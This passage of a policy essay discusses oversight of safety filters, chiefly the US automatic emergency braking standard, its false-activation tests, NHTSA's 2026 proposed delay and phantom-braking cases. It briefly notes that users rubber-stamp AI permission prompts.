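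Officials could start renewing out of habit, though. Claude Code's users approved more than 90 percent of permission prompts, and an official who renews the same form every month may read it no more carefully. Logs can also go unread. Uber recorded video of its safety drivers but rarely watched it. Both measures need someone whose job is to read the record and who has the authority to refuse. FAA evaluators saw the suppression at Guam in 1995, but no rule let them demand a correction.

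In road transport, the US standard for automatic emergency braking covers false positives as well as missed hazards. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) sets test procedures for braking behind another vehicle, braking for pedestrians, and false activation. In the false-activation tests, the car has to drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking sharply.

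Testing for both errors is the right design. A car that brakes for everything would pass the collision tests but fail on the steel plate, and a car with its threshold raised to avoid false alarms would hit the test dummy. But two situations can't represent everything that confuses a braking system. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, truck drivers have reported false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. A car could ignore steel plates and still brake for shadows.

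National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the collision tests require a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' association asked NHTSA to reconsider, and the association's president said that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA made small changes in November 2024. The association sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February, when the new administration began reviewing the rule.

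On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay:

| | Current deadline | Proposed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Major manufacturers | 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2031 |
| Small manufacturers and firms that finish or alter vehicles | 1 September 2030 | 1 September 2032 |

The two-year extension of the automatic emergency braking mandate is only a proposed rule, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts it. Headlines such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* make the change sound final. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a car can detect a fault in its braking system and alert the driver.

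NHTSA says it proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking deadline because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). NHTSA fears that manufacturers could not certify some vehicles in time and so could not legally sell them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it especially puzzling because the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking.

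The delay would not weaken the filters already on the road, since carmakers could leave them unchanged. It will help if carmakers use the time to improve their sensors, so that cars in 2031 avoid more collisions with less needless braking. If they do little until the deadline approaches, buyers will have gone two more years without the stronger protection. The 2025 models are weak evidence of which will happen, because they reached the market more than four years before the deadline.

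No car has had to meet the standard yet, so it is not known whether testing both errors changes how manufacturers set thresholds. Better evidence that outside pressure changes behaviour comes from what happened after accidents. The FAA restored Guam's warning 17 days after the crash and then checked all 193 sites, and Uber removed its braking delay and put a second person in the car. Both organisations could have acted earlier but did so only once investigators were looking. This suggests outside scrutiny works, though a crash adds much more pressure than a routine inspection would.

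An independent regulator can also come under pressure from those it regulates, as the petitions and the lawsuit show. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* interprets the proposal as an invitation to submit evidence that unexpected braking is dangerous, which might lead the agency to reconsider. It is reasonable for a regulator to ask for this evidence, but carmakers hold most of the data on needless braking and have an interest in showing that it is common. The agency would need equally good data on the collisions that a looser system fails to prevent.

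### A filter that nobody can switch off

Banning the off switch stops operators from disabling a filter even when the filter is wrong. Some of the Daimler trucks in NHTSA's investigation reportedly stopped completely in a travel lane, where other vehicles could run into them. A driver whose truck did this every week would have good reason to want the system off, and a rule that kept it on would leave the hazard in place.

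A strict ban with no exception for defects could also have made Tesla's 2021 fault worse by leaving thousands of cars braking for vehicles that their software wrongly detected as reversing.

The objection is strongest against a filter that is poor at telling hazards from harmless situations. If a braking system rarely makes mistakes, few drivers will need to switch it off, and a ban on doing so does them little harm. A regulator that forbids switching off should therefore also limit false positives, as the US standard tries to do, and should be able to order that a faulty system be switched off.

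The rule can also distinguish between cancelling one intervention and disabling the filter. The Tesla drivers who pressed the accelerator to stop a phantom slowdown kept their protection for the next hazard. A driver who cancels every time by reflex has little protection anyway, but the car could record each cancellation. If thousands of drivers cancelled at the same bridge, the manufacturer would know that its software was probably mistaking a shadow for an obstacle there, and could correct that without raising the threshold elsewhere.
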